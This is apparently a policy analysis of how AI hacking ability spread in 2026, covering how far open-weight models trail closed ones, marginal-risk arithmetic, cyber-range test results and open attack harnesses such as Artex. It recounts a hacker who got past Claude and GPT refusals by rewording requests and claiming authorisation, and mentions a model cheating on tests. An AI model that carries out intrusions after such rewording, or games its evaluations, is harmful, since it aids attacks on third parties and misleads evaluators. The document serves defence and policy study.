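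Uren's main example is a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. OALABS Research obtained the hacker's working files and found little sign of expertise. The hacker had edited a résumé on a compromised server, leaving a full name and a LinkedIn profile. The instructions were often vague, and Claude filled in the gaps by researching targets, writing exploits and collecting data. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, stressed that the work was authorised, and carried on. By June, Uren wrote, the same hacker could have done as well with Qwen 3.6, a model that runs on the user's own machine.

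Uren concludes from the case that stronger guardrails will help governments little, because nobody can tell authorised testing from crime without knowing the user's intent. The case can't show how many other people the guardrails deterred, because OALABS studied someone who had got past them. It is also some of the best evidence for the risk argument, since an unskilled person broke into 14 companies because capable agents had become easy to get. It suggests that although one more model of that ability would change little, the spread up to that point had already changed a good deal.

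Hugging Face's April essay gives another reason to care less about individual models. It credits Mythos's results to the combination of model, computing power and purpose-built software, and suggests that smaller models could do similar work inside software written by security experts. If so, publishing the weights gives away only part of an attacking agent, and withholding them protects less because other people can build the rest around a weaker model. Happe and Cito's results with a very small harness suggest that the surrounding software matters less than this, at least for strong models.

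Basic security practice may matter more than either. Saxe's list of the weaknesses that let attackers into most networks is mundane:

- administration pages that anyone on the internet can reach
- logins that require only a password
- old software with known flaws
- accounts with more permissions than they need
- networks without internal barriers
- broken logging

Fixing these weaknesses makes an organisation harder to attack, whatever model the attacker uses. But it may not be enough, since two OpenAI models got through the strong controls of AISI's Zero Energy range, although no defenders were monitoring it.

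Thallam (2026) makes a similar argument about loss of containment in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blaming the laboratories' accidents on faulty test environments that years-old security standards would have prevented. A speaker in ChinaTalk's discussion lists incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the testing company Irregular and AISI, and says the industry knew the danger but failed to take basic precautions.

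Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) generalise this outlook in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change, which will be slower. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, limiting the spread of such models and training them to behave well would not be enough protection. They call resilience the most neglected part of the defences against AI risks and want to make it central. For cyberattacks, resilience would include backups that an intruder can't reach and hospitals that can treat patients while their computers are down.

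Slow organisations can also make the risk worse. A criminal needs nobody's approval to try a new agent, while a hospital may need months to test and install a patch. If human institutions set the pace of change, they may delay defence more than attack, and slow patching is already a premise of the risk argument. Kapoor and colleagues see such bottlenecks as the place to start reform, and they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. The disagreement with people who would delay releases is therefore partly about how much time a delay provides and whether anyone uses it.

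### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

If Hₖ is the expected yearly harm after release number k, the marginal risk of that release (the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already allow) is

**mₖ = Hₖ − Hₖ₋₁**

The second term, the baseline, changes with every release. Opus 4.5 was a frontier model when it came out in November 2025, and it may have added a lot to what an unskilled hacker could do with the tools of the previous summer. By June 2026, if Uren is right about Qwen 3.6, another model of the same ability would have added almost nothing, because the baseline already included its effects.

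Small steps can still add up to a large rise. Suppose expected harm starts at $10 million a year and each of six releases raises it by 15%:

| Release | Harm before | Harm after | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0m | $11.5m | $1.5m |
| 2 | $11.5m | $13.2m | $1.7m |
| 3 | $13.2m | $15.2m | $2.0m |
| 4 | $15.2m | $17.5m | $2.3m |
| 5 | $17.5m | $20.1m | $2.6m |
| 6 | $20.1m | $23.1m | $3.0m |

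These figures are also invented. Each developer could truthfully report that its own model raised harm by only 15%, yet total harm has more than doubled. The marginal risks add up to H₆ − H₀, or about $13 million, and each release accounts for less than a quarter of that.

Competition makes the problem worse. If two companies are about to publish equally capable models a week apart, each can correctly say that holding back would delay the harm by only a week. But if both held back, the harm might not arrive for months.

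The baseline can also fall, because current models do less damage once defenders have fixed the flaws those models can find. A new model that finds different flaws then adds more risk by comparison. A low marginal risk measured in June is therefore weak evidence about the marginal risk of a release in December.

Marginal risk is the right measure for a developer deciding whether to publish one model. Judging whether the overall spread of hacking agents raises total harm requires a comparison with a world in which they spread less. Uren's argument is mostly about the developer's decision, and it can be correct even if total harm is rising.

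### Where the positions part

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that attackers will use AI agents and that defenders should use them too. They disagree on five points.

1. **Speed of spread.** Uren and Saxe think open-weight models follow closed ones so closely that restriction is a losing battle. AISI thinks a lead of a few months is worth having if defenders use it. The answer depends on the length of the diffusion lag and on how much software defenders can fix in that time.

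2. **What else must spread.** If an attacking agent also needs expert-built software, expensive hardware or a skilled operator, many people who download the weights will be able to do little with them. The risk argument assumes that better models reduce these needs and that attackers can rent or copy the rest.

3. **Loss of containment.** People who fear wider spread expect more accidents as agents reach operators with weaker isolation than the laboratories have. Thallam sees failures that ordinary precautions would have prevented. Both can be right, in which case the number of accidents will depend on whether small operators take precautions that several well-funded laboratories neglected.

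4. **Observed harm.** Saxe in July and Lambert in the early autumn both gave weight to the absence of a visible crisis. Attacks since then have weakened that evidence, but a rise in attacks does not by itself establish a rise in losses, or show that published models caused it.

5. **Who gains first.** *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and the balance between cyber offence and defence, holds that neither side has a predetermined advantage and that decisions about research and deployment can shift it. Delangue would give every defender the models as quickly as possible, even though attackers would get them too. Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start with Mythos, which did nothing directly for the organisations it left out.

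## How many months open-weight models trail the leading labs

In most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The figure depends a lot on the comparison. AISI found that the same model was four months behind on one test and seven months behind on another. The lag changed little between July and December, but the best open-weight and closed models both became much better at breaking into networks during that time.

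### How to compute a lag

A tester gives open-weight and closed models the same tasks and records each model's score and release date. The tester then picks a score, looks up when a closed model first reached it and when an open-weight model first did, and subtracts one date from the other:

**L(s) = t_open(s) − t_closed(s)**

Here s is the score, t_open and t_closed are the two dates, and L is the lag. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* applies this method to WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. It plots each group's best score so far as a staircase, and the lag at any score is the horizontal distance between the two staircases.

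That distance can vary with height. Suppose an analyst looks at these invented results at the end of December:

| Score | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | January | July | 6 months |
| 50% | March | August | 5 months |
| 70% | June | October | 4 months |
| 85% | September | none yet | at least 3 months |

A long lag for a recent score can't be measured until enough time has passed, so the apparent one-month drop in the lag at each step may be misleading. If closed models reached 85% in September, then by December an analyst can only have measured a lag of three months or less, or have no measurement because open models haven't reached that score yet. An analyst who drops the unfinished row gets an average of five months and a falling trend, even if the lag for that row eventually turns out to be nine months.

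Testers often estimate the lag by finding the older closed model that a new open-weight model most resembles, then subtracting the release dates. This is quick, but choosing the closest match takes judgement. AISI treats DeepSeek V4-Pro as comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The newsletter Import AI (2026) places the same model somewhere between Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. On that reading, the lag could be five to eight months.

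### Short tasks and a long attack

For its July estimate, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the open-weight models it thought most likely to lead. It gave them 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works). Eighteen tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience. Another 25 call for one to three years of experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

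At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models of four months earlier. Import AI puts the gap with Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. CAISI, using its own tests, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, so this estimate of the lag is better supported than most. CAISI found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

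AISI's other test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack path. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models even when it came out. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, so AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better.

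AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going. It reasonably gives the range results less statistical weight, since it has far fewer ranges than tasks, but a real intrusion is more like a range than a set of separate tasks. The seven-month figure matters more for an attacker who wants to run an agent unattended, and the four-month figure for one who can step in when the agent gets stuck.

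AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found lags of six to ten months. The July results showed a shorter lag, and AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also warned that the comparison only covered the frontier up to February 2026, so it could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the larger jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

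The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full run on the range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Opus model. The short tasks allow a fairer comparison, because AISI could include only those that both models being compared solved every time. On those, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5, or about 45 times as much. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

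### Kimi K3 and the top of the ladder

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together between those dates. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

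ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and divides exploitation into steps. A model first has to reach the faulty code and crash the program, then read and write memory it should not be able to access, then take control of the program's flow. The final step is arbitrary code execution, which means running any instructions the attacker chooses on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 did not reach the final step for any of the flaws, while the best closed models reached it for 20 on average. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap, since a model trained on a competitor's answers learns little from requests that the competitor blocks.

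Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts.

UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into months, but the lag can be calculated from release dates. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, so Kimi K3 trailed it by a little over five months. The lag is shorter when counted from the first complete attack. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the range, on 7 April, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026), and Kimi K3 arrived just over three months later.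 The lag for arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench could not yet be calculated because Kimi K3 had not achieved it.

The five-month figure is more reliable than the three-month one because it uses the average number of steps completed across all ten runs, while the three-month figure depends on a single success. When a model succeeds once in ten attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. But the average counts all steps equally, and TechInformed points out that later steps take more work because they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 17 of 32 is therefore less than 17/32 of the way through.

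The security firm Irregular ran Kimi K3 on its own machines and reached a similar view. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. Closed models first solved some of the scenarios in early 2026, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model the firm had seen solve one. On FrontierCyber, where models look for unknown flaws in real products, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified success. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to reliability over a long operation than to knowledge of hacking.

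### GLM-5.3 and the comparison with Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them.

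Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable of developing attack code as its predecessor, a model only two months older, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and considered GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues compared it with Mythos Preview, a model from their own company, Anthropic. GLM-5.3 came close in their exploit tests, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (2026).

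Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a little over four months after Mythos Preview appeared and released the weights nearly five months after. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview but didn't quite equal it, so the full lag is somewhat longer. Still, Kimi K3 had failed to turn any of 41 browser flaws into full code execution in July. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 achieved something comparable against Firefox by October. A weak result from the leading open-weight model therefore gave defenders very little assurance about the next one.

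Epoch AI's estimate is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch's Cyber ECI, an index of hacking ability, with a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the finding to 16 October. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February 2026. That would put GLM-5.3 about where AISI and CAISI had put GLM-5.2, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling of its ability to build attack code. Counting back from October would give March or April, close to Mythos Preview's release, and the disagreement with Anthropic would almost disappear. But lags are normally measured between releases, so some disagreement probably remains.

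The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.3 is better at some hacking skills than others. A model trained to find vulnerabilities should score best on tests of that skill and lower on an index that combines several kinds of test. Irregular's results also suggest this. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded from an open-weight model. Its average success rate across the 13 was therefore at most 23%, and it would have reached that only by completing those three on every attempt. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average scores on CyScenarioBench of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. GLM-5.3's scores also call for some caution because the model broke the rules in other tests, as Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

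Open-weight models lag less on Epoch AI's general index than on its hacking index. On the general index, the best ones have trailed the leading models by an average of four months since January 2026. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was further behind in general ability than in hacking. Because these two respected testers disagree, there is no good basis for assuming that hacking ability spreads faster or slower than other abilities.

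### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

By the autumn, The Last Ones had become too easy to separate the best models, so AISI built harder ranges. It used three of them to compare Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, concludes that the lag "has broadly held" since July but that openly available models have become more capable.

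In Doing Life, the easiest of the three tests, the model starts inside a small company network and has to complete 23 steps. Every machine runs real-time antivirus, traffic is signed, and the weaker login methods are switched off. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished in three of ten attempts and reached step 20 on average, while Mythos 5 finished in two of ten and averaged step 19 (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

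In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network with no login details. Its only target is a deliberately exposed, vulnerable website, and the machines behind it have current patches and accounts with reduced permissions. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the range once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 came within two steps of the end on its best run. Neither model completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts.

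These results show that the two models have similar abilities, and that an openly available model can work around antivirus software and attack a small network with baseline protection. One success against none is too little evidence to say which model is better, since a model with a true success rate of one in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. Both versions of Doing Life had a planted attack path and no defenders on duty, and AISI did not test other skills such as exploit development.

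Faisal puts the lag at about four and a half months, counting from Mythos 5 to the October release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot published the weights in November. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that a successful attack cost about $42.

### Why the estimates differ

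The table collects the year's results. Starred lags are simple subtractions of release dates, and the others are the testers' or reporters' own figures.

| Open-weight model | Source | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models of January–September 2025 | AISI | Internal evaluations | Frontier of the time | 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
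| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months* |
| GLM-5.2 | Import AI, on AISI's results | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | under 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | The Last Ones, average step | Opus 4.6 | about 5 months* |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | The Last Ones, first full attack | Mythos Preview | just over 3 months* |
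| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | ExploitBench, full code execution | None | not yet matched |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues | Exploit tests | Near Mythos Preview | over 4 months* |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cyber ECI | Frontier at that score | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Faisal, on AISI's results | Three new ranges | Mythos 5 | about 4.5 months |

Much of the variation in estimates of the lag comes from the choice of closed model. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on the new ranges, closed models had reached that level by April, and Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed them by at least six months. Versions of the same model can also differ in ability. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in April, and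 GPT-5.5 in two of ten. By mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview had managed six, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

The lag also depends on the kind of task. GLM-5.2 had a longer lag on the range than on short tasks, and Kimi K3 did much better on the range than at building exploits. A single lag for "cyber" averages over these differences, but an attacker will use whichever ability has spread furthest.

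The lag also depends on which release date is used. Developers often offer a model through their own API before they publish the weights. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks after releasing the model, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Until the weights are out, the developer can still ban accounts or withdraw the model, so the weights' release date is the one to use when the concern is permanent misuse. Using it adds a little to any lag based on the first release of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, but nothing to the lags of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights from the start. Dating closed models raises a similar problem. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected defenders, so most organisations had no head start of their own from that date.

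Testers also set different budgets. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones and 200 million on the new ranges. A larger budget mostly helps models that can still make progress. In July AISI checked whether its budget affected the ranking by raising the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and using the full set of 96 tasks. The open-weight models matched the same closed models as before, which suggests that the budget did not affect the ranking on short tasks, though it may still do so on ranges.

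All of these lags are measured from publicly known models. In August, OpenAI wrote that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the top tier of its safety framework. The gap between open-weight models and the best system inside a lab is therefore larger than the published lag. That extra lead is of little use to defenders without access to the internal system.

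The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards. That is the right way to compare ability, but it overstates the gap for an ordinary criminal, who would have to use a closed model with its refusals, filters and reporting in place. For that person, the open-weight GLM-5.3 may already be the better tool, even though it is still months behind in AISI's tests.

### Zero Energy as the next thing to spread

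GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra opened a new gap over open-weight models when they broke into Zero Energy, a cyber range that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing. AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but the two models beat it the first time AISI used it, in all 23 completed runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

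The models' methods may matter more than their score. AISI says the models treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, and that it had not seen this behaviour in its cyber ranges before. The median cost of a successful run was also falling quickly, from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the cheapest run cost about $50.

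Kimi K3.1 Pro failed all 12 of its attempts on the same range, which is good evidence that it is well behind the Astra models. But that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%, and an attacker can try more than 12 times.

OpenAI published its safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If an open-weight model follows after the usual lag of four to seven months, it should be able to break into Zero Energy between mid-March and mid-June 2027. This could happen sooner, because GPT-6 Astra is older. Britain's NCSC expects much the same. In an assessment quoted by Martin, it says the level of the leading closed models in December 2026 "is likely to become available in open weight models in 2027".

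This forecast assumes that the lag seen after smaller advances will also hold for a larger one. AISI was careful in July not to assume this about Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro then arrived about when the earlier lag implied. The assumption is therefore more reasonable now than in July, but it is still an extrapolation from very few models, all from three Chinese companies.

### From months to a ratio of ability

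A lag of five months means little without knowing how much models improve in five months. Researchers often measure this with a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a fixed success rate, where length means the time a human expert would need. If the time horizon doubles every D months and open-weight models trail by L months, the closed models are ahead by a factor of

**R = 2^(L/D)**

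AISI had estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, but in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Tokenfeed. At that rate, the best closed model could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight model could if the lag is four months (2^(4/4.7)), and about 2.8 times as long if it is seven months (2^(7/4.7)). So if the best closed model could reliably complete tasks that take an expert ten hours, the best open-weight model could manage tasks of about 3.5 to 5.5 hours.

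The doubling time is uncertain and makes a large difference:

| Doubling time | 4-month lag | 6-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 3 months (invented) | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 10.1 |

The February estimate predates Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and both Astra models. Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign of a slowdown. The year-end doubling time is therefore probably shorter than 4.7 months, and the ratios are probably larger than 1.8 and 2.8. The three-month row is there only to show how sensitive the result is.

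The table also shows that open-weight models have cut their lag in months since 2025 but not the gap in ability, because closed models were improving faster. Lags of six to ten months, at the older rate of doubling every eight months, put closed models ahead by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.4. Lags of four to seven months at the newer rate put them ahead by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.8. Defenders therefore have less time to install patches than in 2025, but those who use the best closed model against an attacker with the best open-weight one have kept at least the same advantage and may have gained a little.

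A ratio can also mislead, because breaking into a particular network is closer to all or nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, succeeded every time. At the February rate, four months of progress would be a factor of less than two, yet for that network's owner it was the difference between being safe and being broken into. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so the true difference between the models may be smaller.

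### What would settle whether the lag is shrinking

The evidence supports a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025 but does not show a further decline during 2026. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, Epoch later estimated six to seven months, and AISI's December comparison gave about four and a half. The tests changed as well as the models, so even the flat trend is tentative.

A better estimate of the lag would need the same tests run over a longer period. AISI kept 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could compare new models with older ones, but only eight are at expert level, and the best models will soon pass them all. Ranges leave more room to measure improvement. AISI plans to split the next version of Zero Energy into separate tests for a model that starts outside the network and one that already has a foothold, because a mistake in the original gave models more access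 than AISI intended. The split will make it a better test of hacking, but AISI should also keep running the flawed version to measure the lag, since the Astra results apply only to that version.

It would also need nearly 300 runs of each model, rather than ten, to tell a success rate of 20% from one of 30% by the usual statistical standards. At around $42 a run, that would cost roughly $12,000 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which a government institute can afford. Analysts should then report the lag for each level of ability, with separate dates for API access and the release of weights. They should include the levels that no open-weight model has reached as unfinished cases, rather than leave them out of the calculation.

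The timing of releases will still add noise. An open-weight model that is four months behind when it comes out will be six months behind after another two months, unless a better one has replaced it. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out in three successive months, so the gap had little time to widen between them. If Z.ai and Moonshot both paused for half a year, or stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow even if the closed labs did not speed up.

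Zero Energy is a simpler way to check the lag. If an open-weight model breaks into it before mid-March 2027, the lag behind GPT-6.2 Astra will have been less than four months, shorter than almost every other lag in the table. If none has broken in by mid-June, the lag will be more than seven months.

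## How attack software, model access and skill spread

In AISI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, but AISI supplied the harness, the computing budget and the expertise to set everything up. An attacker who downloads Kimi's weights has to get these elsewhere. If these resources are hard to get, most criminals are further behind the leading labs than the diffusion lag suggests. During 2026, free attack software and stolen model accounts made them much easier to get.

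### What a harness adds

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an agent's success comes from the software around the model. They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine different kinds of flaw in it, along with some safe code that looks dangerous. A group of agents, all running on the same 1.2-billion-parameter model, then searched for the flaws. The model is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

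With the full harness, the agents found all nine planted flaws in about four minutes. The harness used fixed patterns to pick out suspicious code, fed the program a hand-made collection of awkward inputs and recorded any crashes. Riegler and colleagues then switched off the hand-made parts, so the model had to do this work itself. The model never triggered a planted flaw. It pointed to the right line of code for two of the nine and correctly named the type of flaw for one.

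Nearly all of the success therefore came from the harness, but the result is narrow. Riegler and colleagues had revised the harness over five versions using these same nine flaws, and an early version scored 100% only because it read the answers from comments in the code. They accept that the perfect score means little by itself and rely on the difference between the two setups. They also tested only one very small model, so they can't say whether a larger one would need as much help. Happe and Cito's success with a very small harness suggests that strong models need far less.

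Even so, a good harness can make a large difference to a capable model. Riegler and colleagues cite work on AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better harnesses. Publicly ranked harnesses running the same model scored from 20% to 80% on a set of 89 tasks. AgentFlow also ran an open-weight model against a production web browser and found ten previously unknown flaws. Two were critical because they let an attacker escape the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer.

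This complicates the estimates of the diffusion lag. A tester can only measure a model with the harnesses available at the time, so Riegler and colleagues treat a developer's own test as a lower bound on what the model can do. Someone may later publish a better harness that improves every model whose weights are already public. Open-weight agents could then catch up somewhat without anyone releasing a new model.

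Riegler and colleagues also consider the objection that restricting the strong models would still keep typical attackers out, because the small model alone would be no use to them and the harness took months of expert work. They concede this for typical attackers, but reply that governments and organised criminals already have the expertise. They also argue that harnesses "become commodity once published", and they plan to publish theirs.

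Once a developer has spent months building a harness and published it, others can use it without repeating that work. A criminal would have little use for a harness tuned to nine flaws in a tiny program, but by the autumn of 2026, several that work against many real organisations were free to download.

### CyberStrikeAI, Artex and Cairn

CyberStrikeAI, an open-source platform for penetration testing, plans an attack, carries it out, and keeps the evidence so that a person can supervise the work and replay it later. Its download page told people to use it only on systems they owned or had permission to test. Attackers ignored this and used it in a campaign against Fortinet firewalls.

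In October 2026, an attacker used CyberStrikeAI to divide an operation among 44 agents, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). The platform checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses and wrote a report on each in the same format. Such reports, which authorised testers need for their clients, also give an attacker an organised list of ways to break in.

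The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September and withdrew the open-source version two months later because of the abuse. ThreatBook's *News Releases* dates the withdrawal to 26 November and announces a commercial replacement. By October, users of the code-sharing site GitHub had already made more than 1,300 copies. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that independent copies were still online after the withdrawal. ThreatBook could only warn that those copies might not be safe.

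Artex, which became better known, came out in July or August 2026 (accounts differ). Its author goes by Autumn-27 and writes in Chinese. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes how Artex and a similar open-source tool, Cairn, work. The user names a target and an objective, such as getting into a company's network. The agents draw up a plan, look for weaknesses and test possible ways in. They share what they find and change tactics when something fails, so they can work around the clock without constant supervision.

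These tools are harnesses that run whichever model the user chooses. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) reports that Artex accepts models from Anthropic, DeepSeek or any other provider. An attacker can therefore switch to a better model when one comes out and keep the rest of their setup.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that autonomous attacks produce a lot of suspicious activity, which may make them easier to detect. Being detected matters less to a thief who can copy the valuable files before anyone responds.

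Autumn-27 withdrew Artex from GitHub in October and said that the attacks ran "entirely counter to my original intent". The withdrawal had little visible effect. Cox spoke to several people who were distributing copies, and other developers published versions in other languages. The FBI also mentions a commercial edition in an alert reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026).

ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) gives the best indication of how widely Artex has spread. Between June and late November, internet scans found 8,427 publicly accessible Artex control panels, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal. Researchers and authorised testers also run Artex, and one operator may have used several servers, so these panels represent fewer than 8,427 attackers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported in November that at least a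 tenth of some 1,400 exposed copies were running alongside other malicious tools. However, the scans miss every copy behind a firewall, where a careful attacker would put it.

Published attack software is therefore about as hard to recall as published weights. In one way it is harder to contain, because a harness is ordinary code that needs no special hardware. Anyone who can program, or who has a model that can, may be able to improve it. Stopping Artex alone would not be enough either. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) calls it one example of a broader shift. (The notice says "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order, as Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains.)

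### Computing power

Computing power for an ordinary attack is cheap. クラウド Watch's *広がるオープンソースAI攻撃ツール 1社あたり数十ドルの費用で高速攻撃* (2026) puts the AI fees at tens of dollars per target. At an assumed $30 each, an attacker could try 200 organisations for $6,000, which is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a criminal gang. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) reports the FBI's finding that attackers using the Artex tool mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models.

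Finding new flaws in well-tested software costs much more. AgentFlow's work on the browser used 192 graphics processors for seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $65,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The cost of computing power therefore still limits who can search for zero-days in a browser, though it hardly affects searches for default passwords and old flaws.

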